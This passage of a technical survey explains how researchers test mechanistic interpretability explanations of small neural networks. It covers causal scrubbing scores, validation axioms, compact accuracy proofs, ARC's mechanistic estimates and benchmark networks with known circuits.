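$L_{\text{intact}}$ is the network's ordinary loss, $L_{\text{scrubbed}}$ is its loss after the swaps, and $L_{\text{shuffled}}$ is the loss after randomly reassigning the intact network's outputs to the wrong inputs. A score of 100% means the swaps left the average loss unchanged, and 0% means they raised it as much as shuffling did. Scores can fall outside this range.

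### The bracket-balancing transformer

Redwood Research tried the method on a small transformer with three layers of two attention heads each. The transformer classifies strings of up to 40 brackets as balanced or unbalanced. A string is balanced if each opening bracket has its own closing bracket later on. About 26% of the random strings in the test were balanced, and the intact network was right 99.99% of the time.

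The team had already derived an explanation by hand. At each position, the network computes the share of opening brackets from there to the end of the string. A string is balanced if this share is exactly one half for the whole string and never above one half from any later position. For the string `())(()` the shares are:

| Starting position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
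| Rest of the string | `())(()` | `))(()` | `)(()` | `(()` | `()` | `)` |
| Share of opening brackets | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0 |

The string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, but it fails at position 4, where a bracket opens and never closes.

According to the explanation, a head in the first layer computes the shares by spreading its attention evenly over the rest of the string. Neurons in the first two layers turn the shares into passes and failures. Two later heads (the count heads) indicate whether the whole string has equal numbers, and a head in the last layer (the depth head) indicates whether any position fails.

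The team tested increasingly detailed versions:

| Claim | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count heads check for equal numbers, depth head checks every position | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| Count heads also check that the first bracket opens | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| As above, plus where the count heads get their information | 0.55 | 88% | 87% |
| Second claim, plus where the depth head gets its information | 0.97 | 77% | 85% |
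| As above, with corrected shares | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| Both sources of information, with corrected shares | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |

For comparison, the intact network's loss was 0.0003 and the shuffled loss was 4.30.

The first version of the explanation was wrong about strings like `)(()`, which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but start with a closing one. The count heads treat these strings as unbalanced. Following the explanation, the test replaced activations from balanced strings with activations from these strings, which pushed the network towards the wrong answer. Adding the check on the first bracket cut the loss on balanced strings from 1.31 to 0.65. The team noted that the score of 88% alone would not have revealed the mistake. Causal scrubbing penalizes a wrong feature only slightly if it usually agrees with the right one.

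The third claim was that the count heads rely on the first-layer head's output at the first bracket. The test of this claim recovered 88%, but replacing that output with one from a random string still recovered 84%. The four-point difference supports the claim, but most of the 88% doesn't depend on that output.

The depth head was harder to explain. Testing it position by position means drawing up to 40 separate strings, and a stray sign of imbalance from one of them can make the network output "unbalanced". The loss on balanced strings rose to 3.61. Part of the problem was that the first-layer head pays some attention to earlier brackets as well as later ones. Correcting the shares for this raised the score from 77% to 84%.

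When the team combined the two detailed accounts, the loss was roughly the sum of their separate losses. Some of this loss probably comes from a route the explanation leaves out. Early signs suggested that another head detects some depth failures and passes that information to a count head. This may be why that count head often recognised strings as unbalanced when they failed only the depth test.

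The team rejected one improvement as spurious. The depth head's input at each position is a sum of several terms, and a more specific claim about those terms raised the score from 77% to 84% without any correction to the shares. A more specific claim allows more swaps, so it shouldn't make the network perform better. The score rose because the test now drew the terms from different strings, which diluted the stray signs of imbalance. The claim also allows all the terms to come from one string, and testing it that way gives 77% again.

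Despite these problems, the scores were useful for revising explanations. Redwood Research also studied how a two-layer language model continues repeated phrases. A simple explanation recovered 35%, and adding more routes for information raised this to 86%.

### Worse than a constant guess

A member of the team later pointed out that the fully scrubbed bracket network did worse than a program that ignores its input. A program that gives every string a 26% chance of being balanced has a loss of

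$$-0.26\ln0.26-0.74\ln0.74\approx0.573$$

compared with 1.22 for the scrubbed network. On the loss-recovered scale, this constant guess scores about 87%. Only three of the six versions in the table beat it, two of them narrowly.

The scale is generous because its zero point is the loss from shuffled outputs, which is high because those outputs are often both wrong and very confident. A network that gives the correct answer a probability of 1% has a loss of 4.6 on that string, whereas the loss from the constant guess never exceeds 1.35. The team chose shuffled outputs as the baseline because it wanted to explain the network's actual guesses, including how confident they are.

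The same team member still considered the explanation meaningful. The scrubbed network's outputs are still very confident, so its mistakes are penalized heavily, and rescaling the outputs should make it much better than the constant guess. Accuracy gives this view some support, since the scrubbed network was right 82% of the time and always answering "unbalanced" would be right 74% of the time. Tao Lin, who wrote the project's software, replied that nobody else should be expected to care about results worse than a constant guess without very extensive justification. That seems fair, and a constant guess is an easy baseline to include.

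### Errors that cancel out

Scheurer and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, tested the method on simple calculations whose steps they knew. In one, a program added four digits in a fixed order, and they tried explanations with all 24 possible orders. The loss was 0 for the correct order and 68.2 for shuffled answers, and it generally rose as the order became more wrong. Causal scrubbing can therefore detect an explanation with the wrong steps even when those steps would give the same final answer.

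It can also accept an explanation that gives wrong outputs. In another test, a program adds up a list whose last number is either 1 or −1, but its answer is always 2 too high. The false explanation is that the program ignores the last number. Causal scrubbing may then swap that number freely:

| Last number before | Last number after | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
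| 1 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| −1 | −1 | 2 | 2 |

The four cases are equally likely, so the average error stays at 2 and the false explanation recovers 100% of the loss. A network that makes more mistakes allows more of this cancellation, because swaps can improve some of its answers while worsening others.

Scheurer and colleagues recommend looking at the loss on individual inputs. In this example, the average size of the change is 1, which exposes the problem. This check can still miss an error that changes direction, such as an output that goes from 2 too high to 2 too low. Comparing the scrubbed outputs directly with the intact network's outputs would catch that error too.

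Commenters disagreed about whether to make this comparison. One pointed out that researchers sometimes want to explain only the average loss, and that comparing outputs penalises an explanation for not reproducing random interference inside the network. A critic replied that a mechanism with no net effect on one set of inputs may be important on another, so a good explanation should include it. The critic's argument is stronger for toy models, where the aim is usually to describe the whole method.

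Another remedy is to look for the most damaging swaps instead of choosing them at random. If the explanation is right, none of the swaps it allows should matter. In the list example, always changing the last number to 1 raises the average error from 2 to 3. Redwood Research suggested a related approach that lets an adversary add details to the explanation wherever they change the result most. This would also help with explanations that leave out an important mechanism.

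One of causal scrubbing's developers suggested thinking of it as a way to compute an especially demanding prediction from an explanation. If the prediction fails, the explanation has a problem, but a false explanation can still lead to a true prediction.

### The right function by the wrong method

Causal scrubbing tests each node of an explanation only by what it computes. If a single node stands for "sort the list", any sorting method passes. Likewise, an explanation with a single node for "the inputs differ" would pass with either of the XOR formulas from earlier in the report. To distinguish the two formulas, the explanation has to give each neuron its own node and specify its value.

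Scheurer and colleagues gave an example in which a program and its explanation compared two numbers in different ways. The explanation had a loss of 0, compared with 0.49 for shuffled answers. The explanation made no claim about the steps inside its single node, so this isn't strictly a false positive, but a reader can easily assume that such a node describes the obvious method.

The obvious remedy is to split large nodes into smaller ones. Splitting them allows more swaps and usually lowers the score, as it did for the bracket network. A fair comparison between two explanations therefore has to account for their level of detail.

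The data can also limit the test, because causal scrubbing only swaps inputs that give a node exactly the same value. In the AlgZoo networks, for example, a node might hold the largest number so far. Two random lists are unlikely to have exactly the same maximum, so the test could only swap a list with itself, and even a bad explanation of that node would pass. A researcher working on a toy model can avoid this by constructing lists that share a maximum. Redwood Research also experimented with allowing approximate matches, but had not settled how best to define them.

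### What a middling score means

A few months after publishing the method, a member of the team wrote that their biggest regret was thinking they knew how to interpret its scores. They would have been inclined to consider an explanation basically correct if it scored 95%, but with lower scores they couldn't tell whether an explanation was good enough to use or "so wrong as to be basically useless".

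They proposed using the scores to search for explanations, but judging finished explanations by whether they help with another task. For instance, a researcher could use an explanation to construct inputs that fool the network, or to tell which of several mechanisms it is using. The confirmed prediction that a small addition network would fail on long carries is a good example of this kind of evidence.

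In a later review, Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's developers, still considered it the most reasonable measure of how much an explanation covers, but thought its main contribution was negative results about interpretability. Those results led the team to abandon interpretability research a few months later. Shlegeris suspected that few others had adopted the method partly because it is a nuisance to implement and makes explanations look bad, and thought the explanations look bad because they are unimpressive.

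Shlegeris was pessimistic about explanations of networks larger than toy models, and doubted that anyone had ever produced a very faithful one. Another researcher replied that people had used causal scrubbing on many toy models with decent success. In that researcher's own tests, the published explanation of modular addition held up quite well.

### Checking the values in between

Causal scrubbing judges an explanation by its effect on the network's final loss. It doesn't directly check whether the intermediate activations have the meanings the explanation gives them. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) proposes a set of conditions, called axioms, that cover both.

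They treat an explanation as a program whose steps line up with the network's. The researcher supplies two translations for each step. One reads the network's activations and turns them into the explanation's terms, such as a list of clauses. The other turns the explanation's values back into activations. The explanation then has to pass four checks:

| | Internal values | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
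| One step | Given the network's values before the step, the explanation predicts its values after it | Replacing the step with the explanation's version leaves the answer unchanged |
| All steps so far | Given only the input, the explanation predicts the network's current values | Replacing all the steps so far leaves the answer unchanged |

An explanation doesn't have to pass on every input. For each check, Palumbo and colleagues estimate the share of inputs on which the explanation fails and report an upper confidence limit for that share. The checks that test all the steps so far together are necessary because small errors can build up. If each of ten steps failed on 5% of inputs, the whole chain could fail on as many as half.

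Their new case study is a two-layer transformer trained on 2-SAT. In this logic problem, each clause contains two conditions, such as "$x_1$ is true or $x_3$ is false", and the model must decide whether any choice of true and false values satisfies every clause. The formulas had ten clauses and up to five variables, which allows at most 32 choices. The network was 99.76% accurate.

In their explanation, the first layer groups the symbols into clauses. Each of 34 neurons in the second layer then responds to formulas that certain choices satisfy. If any of these neurons is active, the network classifies the formula as satisfiable. The researchers compared two accounts of the neurons. In the simple one, each neuron has a list of choices and becomes active if at least one of them satisfies the formula. The other gives each neuron a decision tree, which can also represent choices that make the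 neuron less active.

| Check on all steps up to the 34 neurons | Simple account | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Fails to predict which neurons are active | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| Changes the network's answer when it replaces those steps | 0.29% | 1.28% |

A formula counts as a failure in the first row if the account is wrong about even one of the 34 neurons. The decision trees describe the neurons more accurately, but the simple account better preserves the network's answers, so a researcher who tested only the outputs would have chosen the less accurate description. The rankings can differ because one active neuron is enough for the answer "satisfiable", so mistakes about the others often have no effect.

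The second row also depends on how the researchers converted the explanation's values back into activations. They set every active neuron to 2, although they counted anything above 0.5 as active. Without this boost, the simple account changed 13.5% of the answers and the decision trees changed 24.9%. The low failure rates therefore show that the network answers correctly when the chosen neurons are strongly active, which is a weaker result than reproducing its normal activations.

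The explanation of the first layer predicted internal values very well. The clauses the researchers read from the activations matched the real ones on every test formula when they ignored the order of the two conditions within a clause. But replacing the whole layer with the explanation's version changed up to 4.2% of the final answers. The replacement used average values for some positions and ignored influence from earlier clauses, which removed details that occasionally mattered.

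Palumbo and colleagues also tested the circle explanation of modular addition. They noted that Nanda and colleagues had supplied evidence similar to the one-step checks, but none for whether errors build up across steps. The explanation passed their checks with no failures, which puts the failure rate below about 0.03%. Because its intermediate values are continuous, the researchers had to decide when to count two values as equal. For the sines and cosines of the summed angles, they counted two sets of values as equal if they had the same effects on later steps in both the explanation and the network. When they instead rounded these values to one decimal place, the explanation failed to match the network on essentially every input.

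## Turning an explanation into a bound or estimate of accuracy

Running a toy model on every possible input gives its accuracy without any understanding of the network. A good explanation should make it possible to find the accuracy with less computation. ARC did this when it predicted the error rate of its ten-parameter network from a handful of weights. The amount of computation an explanation saves, together with the accuracy of the answer, therefore measures how much the explanation covers.

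A researcher can use the shortcut to prove a lower bound on accuracy, or just to estimate it. A compact proof is a proof of such a bound that takes less computation than trying every input.

### Margin and distance

One way to build such a proof has four steps:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly and leaves out everything else in the real one.
2. Find the idealised network's margin on each input, which is the right answer's logit minus the highest wrong logit.
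3. Bound the distance between the two networks, meaning the most that the left-out parts could change the gap between any two logits.
4. Count the inputs on which the margin is larger than the distance. The real network must get all of these right, so their share is a lower bound on its accuracy.

Here are three invented inputs, for a network where the researcher has shown that the distance is at most 3:

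| Input | Idealised margin | Change from left-out parts | Real margin | Real network | Proved right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | −1 | 4 | Right | Yes |
| B | 2 | −0.5 | 1.5 | Right | No |
| C | 1 | −1.5 | −0.5 | Wrong | No |

The proof covers only A, so it guarantees an accuracy of one third, although the true figure is two thirds. The researcher can't fill in the third and fourth columns without running the real network. Better algebra might bring the distance down to 1.6, which is still enough to cover all three changes. B would then pass, and the guaranteed accuracy would rise to the true two thirds. C can never pass, because no valid distance is below 1.5.

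Checking inputs one at a time like this saves no computation. A compact proof has to handle them in large groups, with one worst-case margin and one distance for each group. Suppose a network finds the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63, and a researcher can prove that the network is right whenever the largest number is at least 7. Lists whose largest number is below 7 make up $(7/64)^4$ of the total, or about 0.014%, so the network's accuracy is at least 99.98%.

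### The largest of four numbers

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) wrote proofs for this task in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 one-layer transformers from different seeds, each with a single attention head and no ReLU layer. The models' average accuracy was 99.92%.

According to their explanation, the head attends mainly to the largest number and copies it to the output. Increasing a number by one multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, so a 60 gets about 41 times as much as a 57. The order of the numbers hardly matters. When the team removed the weights that let attention depend on position, average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%. They worked out the explanation on one network, then checked its main measurements on all 151.

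Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies, which use the explanation to different degrees. One, brute force, runs the network on all 16.8 million lists and gives its exact accuracy.

Another strategy checks only simplified lists, which contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. To cover 3, 9, 5, 7, for example, it checks lists such as 3, 9, 3, 7 and 5, 9, 5, 7. The head's output is a weighted average of what it copies from each number. The team used this to show that a network that is right on the simplified versions of a list is also right on the list itself. The number of cases grows with the cube of the number of symbols, not the fourth power.

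The other 100 strategies avoid even this. They put all the numbers well below the largest into one group and assume the worst about what the head copies from them. They also assume the worst about the last number, which has a small direct effect on the output, so they don't need to check it with every possible largest number.

| Proof | Average bound | Work | Numbers left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
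| Brute force | 99.92% | Running the network on 16.8 million lists | 1 billion |
| Simplified lists | 95.3% | 34 million operations | 16,000 |
| Grouped small numbers | 70.2% | 2 million operations | 8,000 |

The second proof takes about two arithmetic operations per possible list, and the third takes one operation for every eight lists. The last column is the team's measure of how little a proof uses the explanation. It counts the numbers one would still have to fill in by observation if the explanation's structure were correct. For brute force, these numbers are the 64 logits for every list.

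Shorter proofs use more of the explanation, but they guarantee a lower accuracy. Gross and colleagues describe a proof as a "pessimal ablation", in which the researcher replaces everything the explanation leaves out with the most damaging values possible. This is the opposite of optimal ablation, and it explains why a proof can guarantee only 70% accuracy for a network that is almost always right.

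### One trick, twice the bound

The 70.2% also depends on a piece of algebra that the team calls the mean+diff trick. Suppose the margin is the sum of two terms that share one number, and checking every combination would take too long. One can find the minimum of each term separately and add them, but the two minimums may occur at different values of the shared number, as in this made-up case:

| Shared number | First term | Second term | Lowest possible sum |
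|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 9 to 11 | 9 |
| 2 | 10 | −1 to 1 | 9 |

Adding the separate minimums, 0 and −1, gives a bound of −1, but the true minimum is 9. The bound improves if the second term's average for each shared number (10 and 0) is moved into the first term. The first term is then always 10 and the second is never below −1, so the bound is 9.

Without this trick, the same proof guarantees an average accuracy of only 34.9%, with about the same amount of computation. The explanation helps researchers decide where to apply the trick, since it shows which terms barely vary. But the networks and the explanation are the same in both cases, so half of the guarantee depended on the proof technique.

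Gross and colleagues also found that the bound is tighter when the explanation fits better. If attention depends only on the size of the number attended to, the table of attention scores should contain a single pattern. In the trained networks, the strongest pattern is on average about 620 times as strong as the next. Proofs that keep only this pattern gave tighter bounds for networks in which it was more dominant. In the class of proofs with the clearest trend, dominance accounted for 41% of the variation in the bound. This supports using bounds to grade explanations, though more than half of the variation had other causes.

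The team found no efficient way to check the copying step, which they attribute partly to not understanding how the weights carry it out. They also concede that the proofs gave no qualitatively new insights about the networks.

### Small errors that add up

The attention scores come from multiplying four weight matrices. Gross and colleagues tried to shorten the proof further by keeping only the dominant pattern in each matrix. This approximates the final scores well, and the leftovers are small and look like noise. However, the team couldn't rule out that the leftovers reinforce one another when multiplied. Allowing for that worst case gave an error limit orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless.

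As a simpler example, suppose 100 errors are each 1 or −1. Their sum could be as large as 100, but with random signs its magnitude is typically about 10. The weights of a trained network are fixed, so a researcher can't assume random signs in a proof. The bound has to be 100 unless the researcher finds a reason the errors cancel or adds them all up.

Gross and colleagues speculate that in many cases there is no short reason that a person could understand. If so, proofs about larger networks face a serious obstacle, since every extra layer adds more leftovers. One remedy they suggest is to replace worst-case guarantees with reasoning about what typically happens.

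### Proving that a layer computes an integral

ReLU layers are harder to bound than attention heads. Yip and colleagues wanted a bound for the layer that adds up thin rectangles in modular addition. They wanted to compute it in roughly the time it takes to read the weights once, without running the layer on every input.

The layer receives waves at half the angle it needs. Write $\theta$ for the angle of the sum, $w_k(a+b)$, and $\gamma$ for the angle of a candidate answer, $w_kc$. Since each neuron doubles its input phase $\phi$, infinitely many evenly spread neurons would add up to an integral with an exact solution:

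$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\text{ReLU}\left(\cos\left(\tfrac{\theta}{2}+\phi\right)\right)\cos(\gamma+2\phi)\,d\phi=\tfrac23\cos(\theta-\gamma)$$

The right-hand side is the score in the circle explanation, apart from the factor of 2/3. A real layer has only 512 neurons, so its sum is an approximation.

This makes the layer's error a calculus problem. The curve never has a slope steeper than 2. At a distance of 0.01 from a neuron's phase, it can therefore differ from the height of that neuron's rectangle by at most 0.02. Adding up these worst cases takes one pass through the neurons, and the result holds for every pair of inputs and every candidate answer, because the limit on the slope is the same for all of them. Yip and colleagues then add an allowance for output phases that are not exactly double the input phases. (They apply the argument to half of the ReLU, using $\text{ReLU}(x)=x/2+|x|/2$.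 The $x/2$ half is linear, and they can compress it without an integral.)

For the four frequencies in their main network, the errors as a fraction of the integral's typical size were:

| Frequency | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual error, from running every input | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Proved limit on the error | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

Yip and colleagues aimed for a limit below 1, which is enough to show that the integral is informative about the layer. But the proved limits are 11 to 16 times the actual errors. The rectangles crowd together in some places and leave gaps in others, and neighbouring errors partly cancel, but the team has no quick way to calculate by how much. The limits also apply only to this layer's outputs, so they don't by themselves guarantee any level of accuracy for the whole network.

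The integral is accurate to within 5%, although the bottom row alone might suggest that it describes the layer poorly. When a bound on a toy model is loose, researchers can find out why by running the idealised network and the real one on every input. If the two differ a lot, the explanation is wrong or incomplete, but if they hardly differ, the proof is making the bound loose. A tight bound counts in favour of an explanation only if the proof also took little compute, because brute force gives the tightest bound without explaining anything.

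### Estimates without a guarantee

ARC drops the requirement of proof. In its view, explaining a trained network means producing a mechanistic estimate of its performance, one deduced from the network's structure rather than from its results on sample inputs. Such estimates can be very crude. For example, before analyzing a network that picks one of ten positions, one could estimate its accuracy at 10%.

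ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates how deduction differs from sampling. Suppose a rough analysis suggests that a network's average output is 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of 100 inputs. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimate would rise only to 100 divided by the number of possible inputs, because nothing in the analysis connects the 100 checked inputs to the rest. Raising it to 1 requires a structural reason why the network always outputs 1.

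The practical test is to compare squared error with that of random sampling for the same amount of computation. If a network has accuracy $p$, running it on $N$ random inputs gives an average squared error of

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{N}$$

For the 432-parameter network, with $p=0.953$, 10,000 runs give a typical error of about 0.2 percentage points. A mechanistic method that uses as much computation must be at least as accurate. One accurate estimate could be luck, so ARC averages the squared error over many networks. It gets these networks by retraining from other seeds or, with less computation, by adding noise to the weights.

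Knowing the structure of a problem can greatly reduce the number of samples needed to estimate a probability. In another of ARC's examples, an event happens only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Someone who knows this can estimate each probability separately and multiply the results, using about three million samples in total. Without that knowledge, they would need around $10^{18}$ samples to see the event at all.

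ARC conjectures that, given a suitable explanation, some mechanistic method can always at least match sampling, which it calls the matching sampling principle. The explanation can't be much longer than the network's list of weights. Even a short explanation could simply state the network's accuracy, so ARC requires the method to do as well as sampling, on average, at answering randomly chosen questions about the network. The principle is unproven. Hilton says the evidence is mainly examples where it seems to hold, a lack of compelling counterexamples, and more abstract philosophical reasoning.

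### Counting surprise in bits

An accuracy estimate can match sampling even if the explanation behind it is incomplete, so ARC uses surprise accounting to test for completeness. A result that had a one-in-$2^k$ chance of happening counts as $k$ bits of surprise. The total includes every surprising result found while working out the explanation, plus any surprise that remains about the network's accuracy afterwards. ARC considers a network fully understood if this total is no more than the bits of optimisation that went into selecting the network. For example, choosing the best of 1,024 random networks counts as ten bits of optimisation.

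ARC's count for the ten-parameter network goes like this:

| Step | Bits |
|---|---|
| Standardise the scale of the neurons | 0 |
| Check the signs of all 10 weights, and whether each of the 4 hidden-state weights is above or below 1 in size | 14 |
| Derive the form of the linear pieces | 0 |
| Check which coefficient is larger in each of the 4 pieces with one active neuron | 4 |
| Check that the coefficients are equal to within 1 part in $2^{11}$ in the 2 pieces with both neurons active | 22 |
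| Surprise left about the accuracy | About 0 |
| **Total** | **40** |

Standardising and deriving add no bits because they don't depend on the values of the weights. The near-equality adds 11 bits in each of two pieces because two unrelated numbers would rarely agree so closely.

The count could be slightly lower, because the four comparisons follow from the size checks. For example, when $x_0$ is positive and only the plus neuron is on, the coefficients are $up$ and $u$, so the first can't be larger than the second if $p$ is at most 1. Leaving out the four comparisons brings the total to 36 bits.

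Whether 40 or 36 bits is low enough is a matter of judgement. ARC considers it plausible that training used about that much optimisation, since reaching such high accuracy probably required making the coefficients nearly equal. But ARC didn't measure the amount, and the only firm limit it gives is the storage size of the weights, 320 bits (ten weights of 32 bits each).

The same method fails on deeper networks because the number of linear pieces grows exponentially. Two neurons over two steps have at most 16 on-off patterns, while sixteen neurons over ten steps have up to $2^{160}$, although most of these never occur. Each piece adds at least one bit of surprise, so the total soon exceeds the 13,824 bits needed to store 432 weights. The computation grows just as fast, so sampling also takes less compute. On the 32-parameter network, ARC used approximate symmetries to save enough computation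 to roughly match the efficiency of sampling.

### The 432-parameter challenge

In January 2026, ARC challenged other researchers to design a method that estimates the accuracy of the 432-parameter network as well as sampling does with the same amount of computation. It also released five networks with the same architecture, trained from other seeds, on which a good method should work too. ARC said it would consider success on most of its larger AlgZoo networks a major research breakthrough.

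Nobody appears to have met the challenge in 2026. After readers of ARC's post offered partial explanations, Hilton wrote that "we are not much closer to succeeding". Hilton's assessment did not cover ARC's research on other networks, which has progressed much more.

That research starts with untrained networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are plain stacks of neuron layers. Their method describes the activations in each layer by their averages, variances, covariances and higher-order statistics called cumulants, and calculates each layer's statistics from those of the previous layer. The calculation of the minus neuron's mean in the hand-built network, $1/\sqrt\pi$, is a small example of this approach, because it used the known distribution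 of the neuron's input instead of samples.

On networks with 256 neurons per layer, the best versions of the method beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. The method was particularly good at estimating the probabilities of rare events. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples, it estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with an error of less than 30%, while a sample of that size would usually contain no such event.

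The 432-parameter network is a bad match for this method in nearly every respect. It has only 16 neurons, which it applies ten times in a row. The method's error shrinks as layers get wider, and tracking more statistics can increase the error in narrow networks. The network's weights are trained, but Wu, Lecomte and colleagues have good guarantees only for random weights. It also reuses the same weights at every step, which ARC expects to make even random recurrent networks much harder to handle, because reuse allows more interesting structure to arise.

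ARC nevertheless hopes to start from random networks and then adapt its methods to each step of training. In 2026, ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd launched a contest to improve the estimates. The warm-up round used random networks with 8 hidden layers, and Phase 1 raised this to 32. Phase 2 used networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep, and submissions closed on 17 October, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). AIcrowd calls methods for trained networks the ultimate goal and "remarkably hard".

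Hilton said the contest did not use trained networks because entrants could train many similar networks in advance, measure them, and fit a program that predicts a network's average output from its weights. Mechanistic methods would struggle to beat such a program, even though it might not explain how any of the networks work. Even in the warm-up round, the best entries seem to have combined ARC's cumulant method with learned networks that took the method's estimates as input.

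### Explanations that people can't read

A person may learn nothing from a good mechanistic estimate. ARC expects the structure of most networks to be far too complex for anyone to understand fully. Its explanations would be written in a formal language and used as input to an algorithm, and they may be as large and as hard to read as the network itself. ARC describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic, but perhaps not as interpretability.

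This makes sense for ARC, which wants to estimate how often an AI system would do something catastrophic and needs only an accurate number for that. But a researcher who wants to know whether the 432-parameter network really uses leave-one-out maxima can use an estimate only if it is derived from that explanation and becomes less accurate when the researcher changes the explanation. Hilton suspects that people could extract useful insights from very accurate estimation algorithms, but says it "remains to be seen" how well this works in practice.

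## How reliable the tests are when the mechanism is known

When an explanation passes or fails a test on a trained network, researchers can't tell from the result alone whether the test was right. To find out how often a test is wrong, they can run it on networks whose mechanism they fixed in advance. A good test should accept the true explanation of such a network and reject false ones. Setting weights by hand, as ARC did for its two-neuron network, is slow, so researchers have found two ways to produce many such networks.

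### Compiling a program into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns a short program into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose instructions roughly match a transformer's parts. Some instructions change each item in a sequence separately, as a layer of neurons does, and others select positions and average their values, as an attention head does.

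Their main example does the same job as a tiny transformer described earlier: at each position, it outputs the share of letters so far that are x. The program marks each x with a 1 and every other letter with a 0, then averages the marks up to and including the current position:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | x | a | c | x |
| Mark | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Output | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

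Tracr works out which values each variable in the program can take, translates each instruction into neurons or an attention head, and arranges these in layers so that every step comes after the ones it depends on. Each variable gets its own slots in the list of numbers that passes from layer to layer, so a researcher knows where every step happens. In the example, twelve of the list's 14 slots hold the input (mainly letters and positions), one holds the mark and one holds the output.

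Compiled networks are very different from trained ones, though. Most of a compiled network's weights and activations are zero, and its variables never share slots. A method might succeed on compiled networks only because of this simple structure. Lindner and colleagues therefore advise treating such evaluations as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation".

The researchers also tried to make the networks more realistic by training a compression step that squeezes the variables into fewer slots. The example above still works with six slots. A compressed sorting network also reached almost perfect accuracy, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the original's, where 1 means the same direction. The original stores each item's destination with one slot per position, while the compressed network seems to store it as a single number. Although the training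 penalised differences at every layer, the program was no longer an exact description of the network.

### Training a network to follow a circuit

*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) contains 86 transformers trained in the usual way, except that the loss penalises departures from a chosen circuit. Eighty-five follow compiled programs, and one follows a simplified version of the IOI circuit.

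The basic technique uses interchange interventions during training. The training program swaps the activations of a part that should compute some variable, makes the same swap in the chosen circuit, and penalises any difference between the two outputs. However, it never touches the parts that should play no role. Suppose a network should compute $3x+2$ by adding the outputs of three nodes, and the circuit assigns the whole job to the first node:

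| Node | Output | Output after swapping in its value for another input $s$ | Network's total after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $3x+2$ | $3s+2$ | $3s+2$, as the circuit predicts |
| Second | $x$ | $s$ | $3x+2+s-x$, but should be $3x+2$ |
| Third | $-x$ | $-s$ | $3x+2+x-s$, but should be $3x+2$ |

The second and third nodes normally cancel, so the network is always right and passes every swap on the first node. Yet the other two nodes affect the output, although according to the circuit they should not. The function and the three nodes come from Gupta and colleagues, but the node outputs are made up. Their stricter version of the technique also swaps activations outside the circuit and penalises any change in the output. They trained their 16 main networks until both kinds of swap gave the right output on every validation input.

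The resulting weights are distributed similarly to those of ordinary trained networks. ACDC, an automated method for finding circuits, also behaves on these networks more like it does on ordinary networks than on compiled ones. But the networks are very small, and each does only one task. Their gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes, are also unusually small. Gupta and colleagues think the small gradients may be why some gradient-based methods did worse than ACDC at finding the circuits.

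In InterpBench networks, only the parts in the circuit matter under resampling and mean ablation, but some parts outside it also matter under zero ablation. This is because the training allows those parts to contribute a constant, and replacing a constant with zero can change the answer. Gupta and colleagues concede that the circuits may be "not entirely true", but note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable anyway. The mechanism is therefore known for tests that use resampling or mean ablation, but less certain for tests that use zero ablation.

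### Higher scores for worse circuits

Methods that search for circuits usually pick the candidate with the best faithfulness score. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, asked how often that candidate reproduces the network's behaviour less well than a rival of the same size. They call this misranking. They studied ten InterpBench networks and four tasks in pretrained language models, including IOI. The procedure was:

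1. Start from the known circuit or, for the language models, the published one. Remove $k$ randomly chosen components and add $k$ from outside it, so that the size stays the same. The team varied $k$ from a single component to 75% of the circuit, with 30 random versions at each level.
2. Ablate everything outside each circuit and score how close its output probabilities are to the intact network's, using 100 prompts.
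3. On 100 new prompts, measure how often the circuit gives the same answer as the intact network. This step always uses resample ablation. (For one task, which asks for a year later than a given one, the team measured correct answers instead.)
4. Compare the altered circuits in pairs. A pair is misranked if the circuit with the better score does worse on the new prompts.

The results depended heavily on the ablation used for the score:

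| Ablation used for the score | Pairs misranked, language models | Median loss | Pairs misranked, InterpBench | Median loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resample | 4.4–7.8% | 1.0 points | 0.7–16.3% | 0.5 points |
| Mean | 6.2–24.7% | 3.0 points | 1.1–21.6% | 1.5 points |
| Zero | 18.6–53.4% | 14.1 points | 8.4–70.2% | 13.7 points |

Each range runs from the best task to the worst. The loss is how many percentage points of agreement a researcher gives up by choosing the higher-scoring circuit in a misranked pair.

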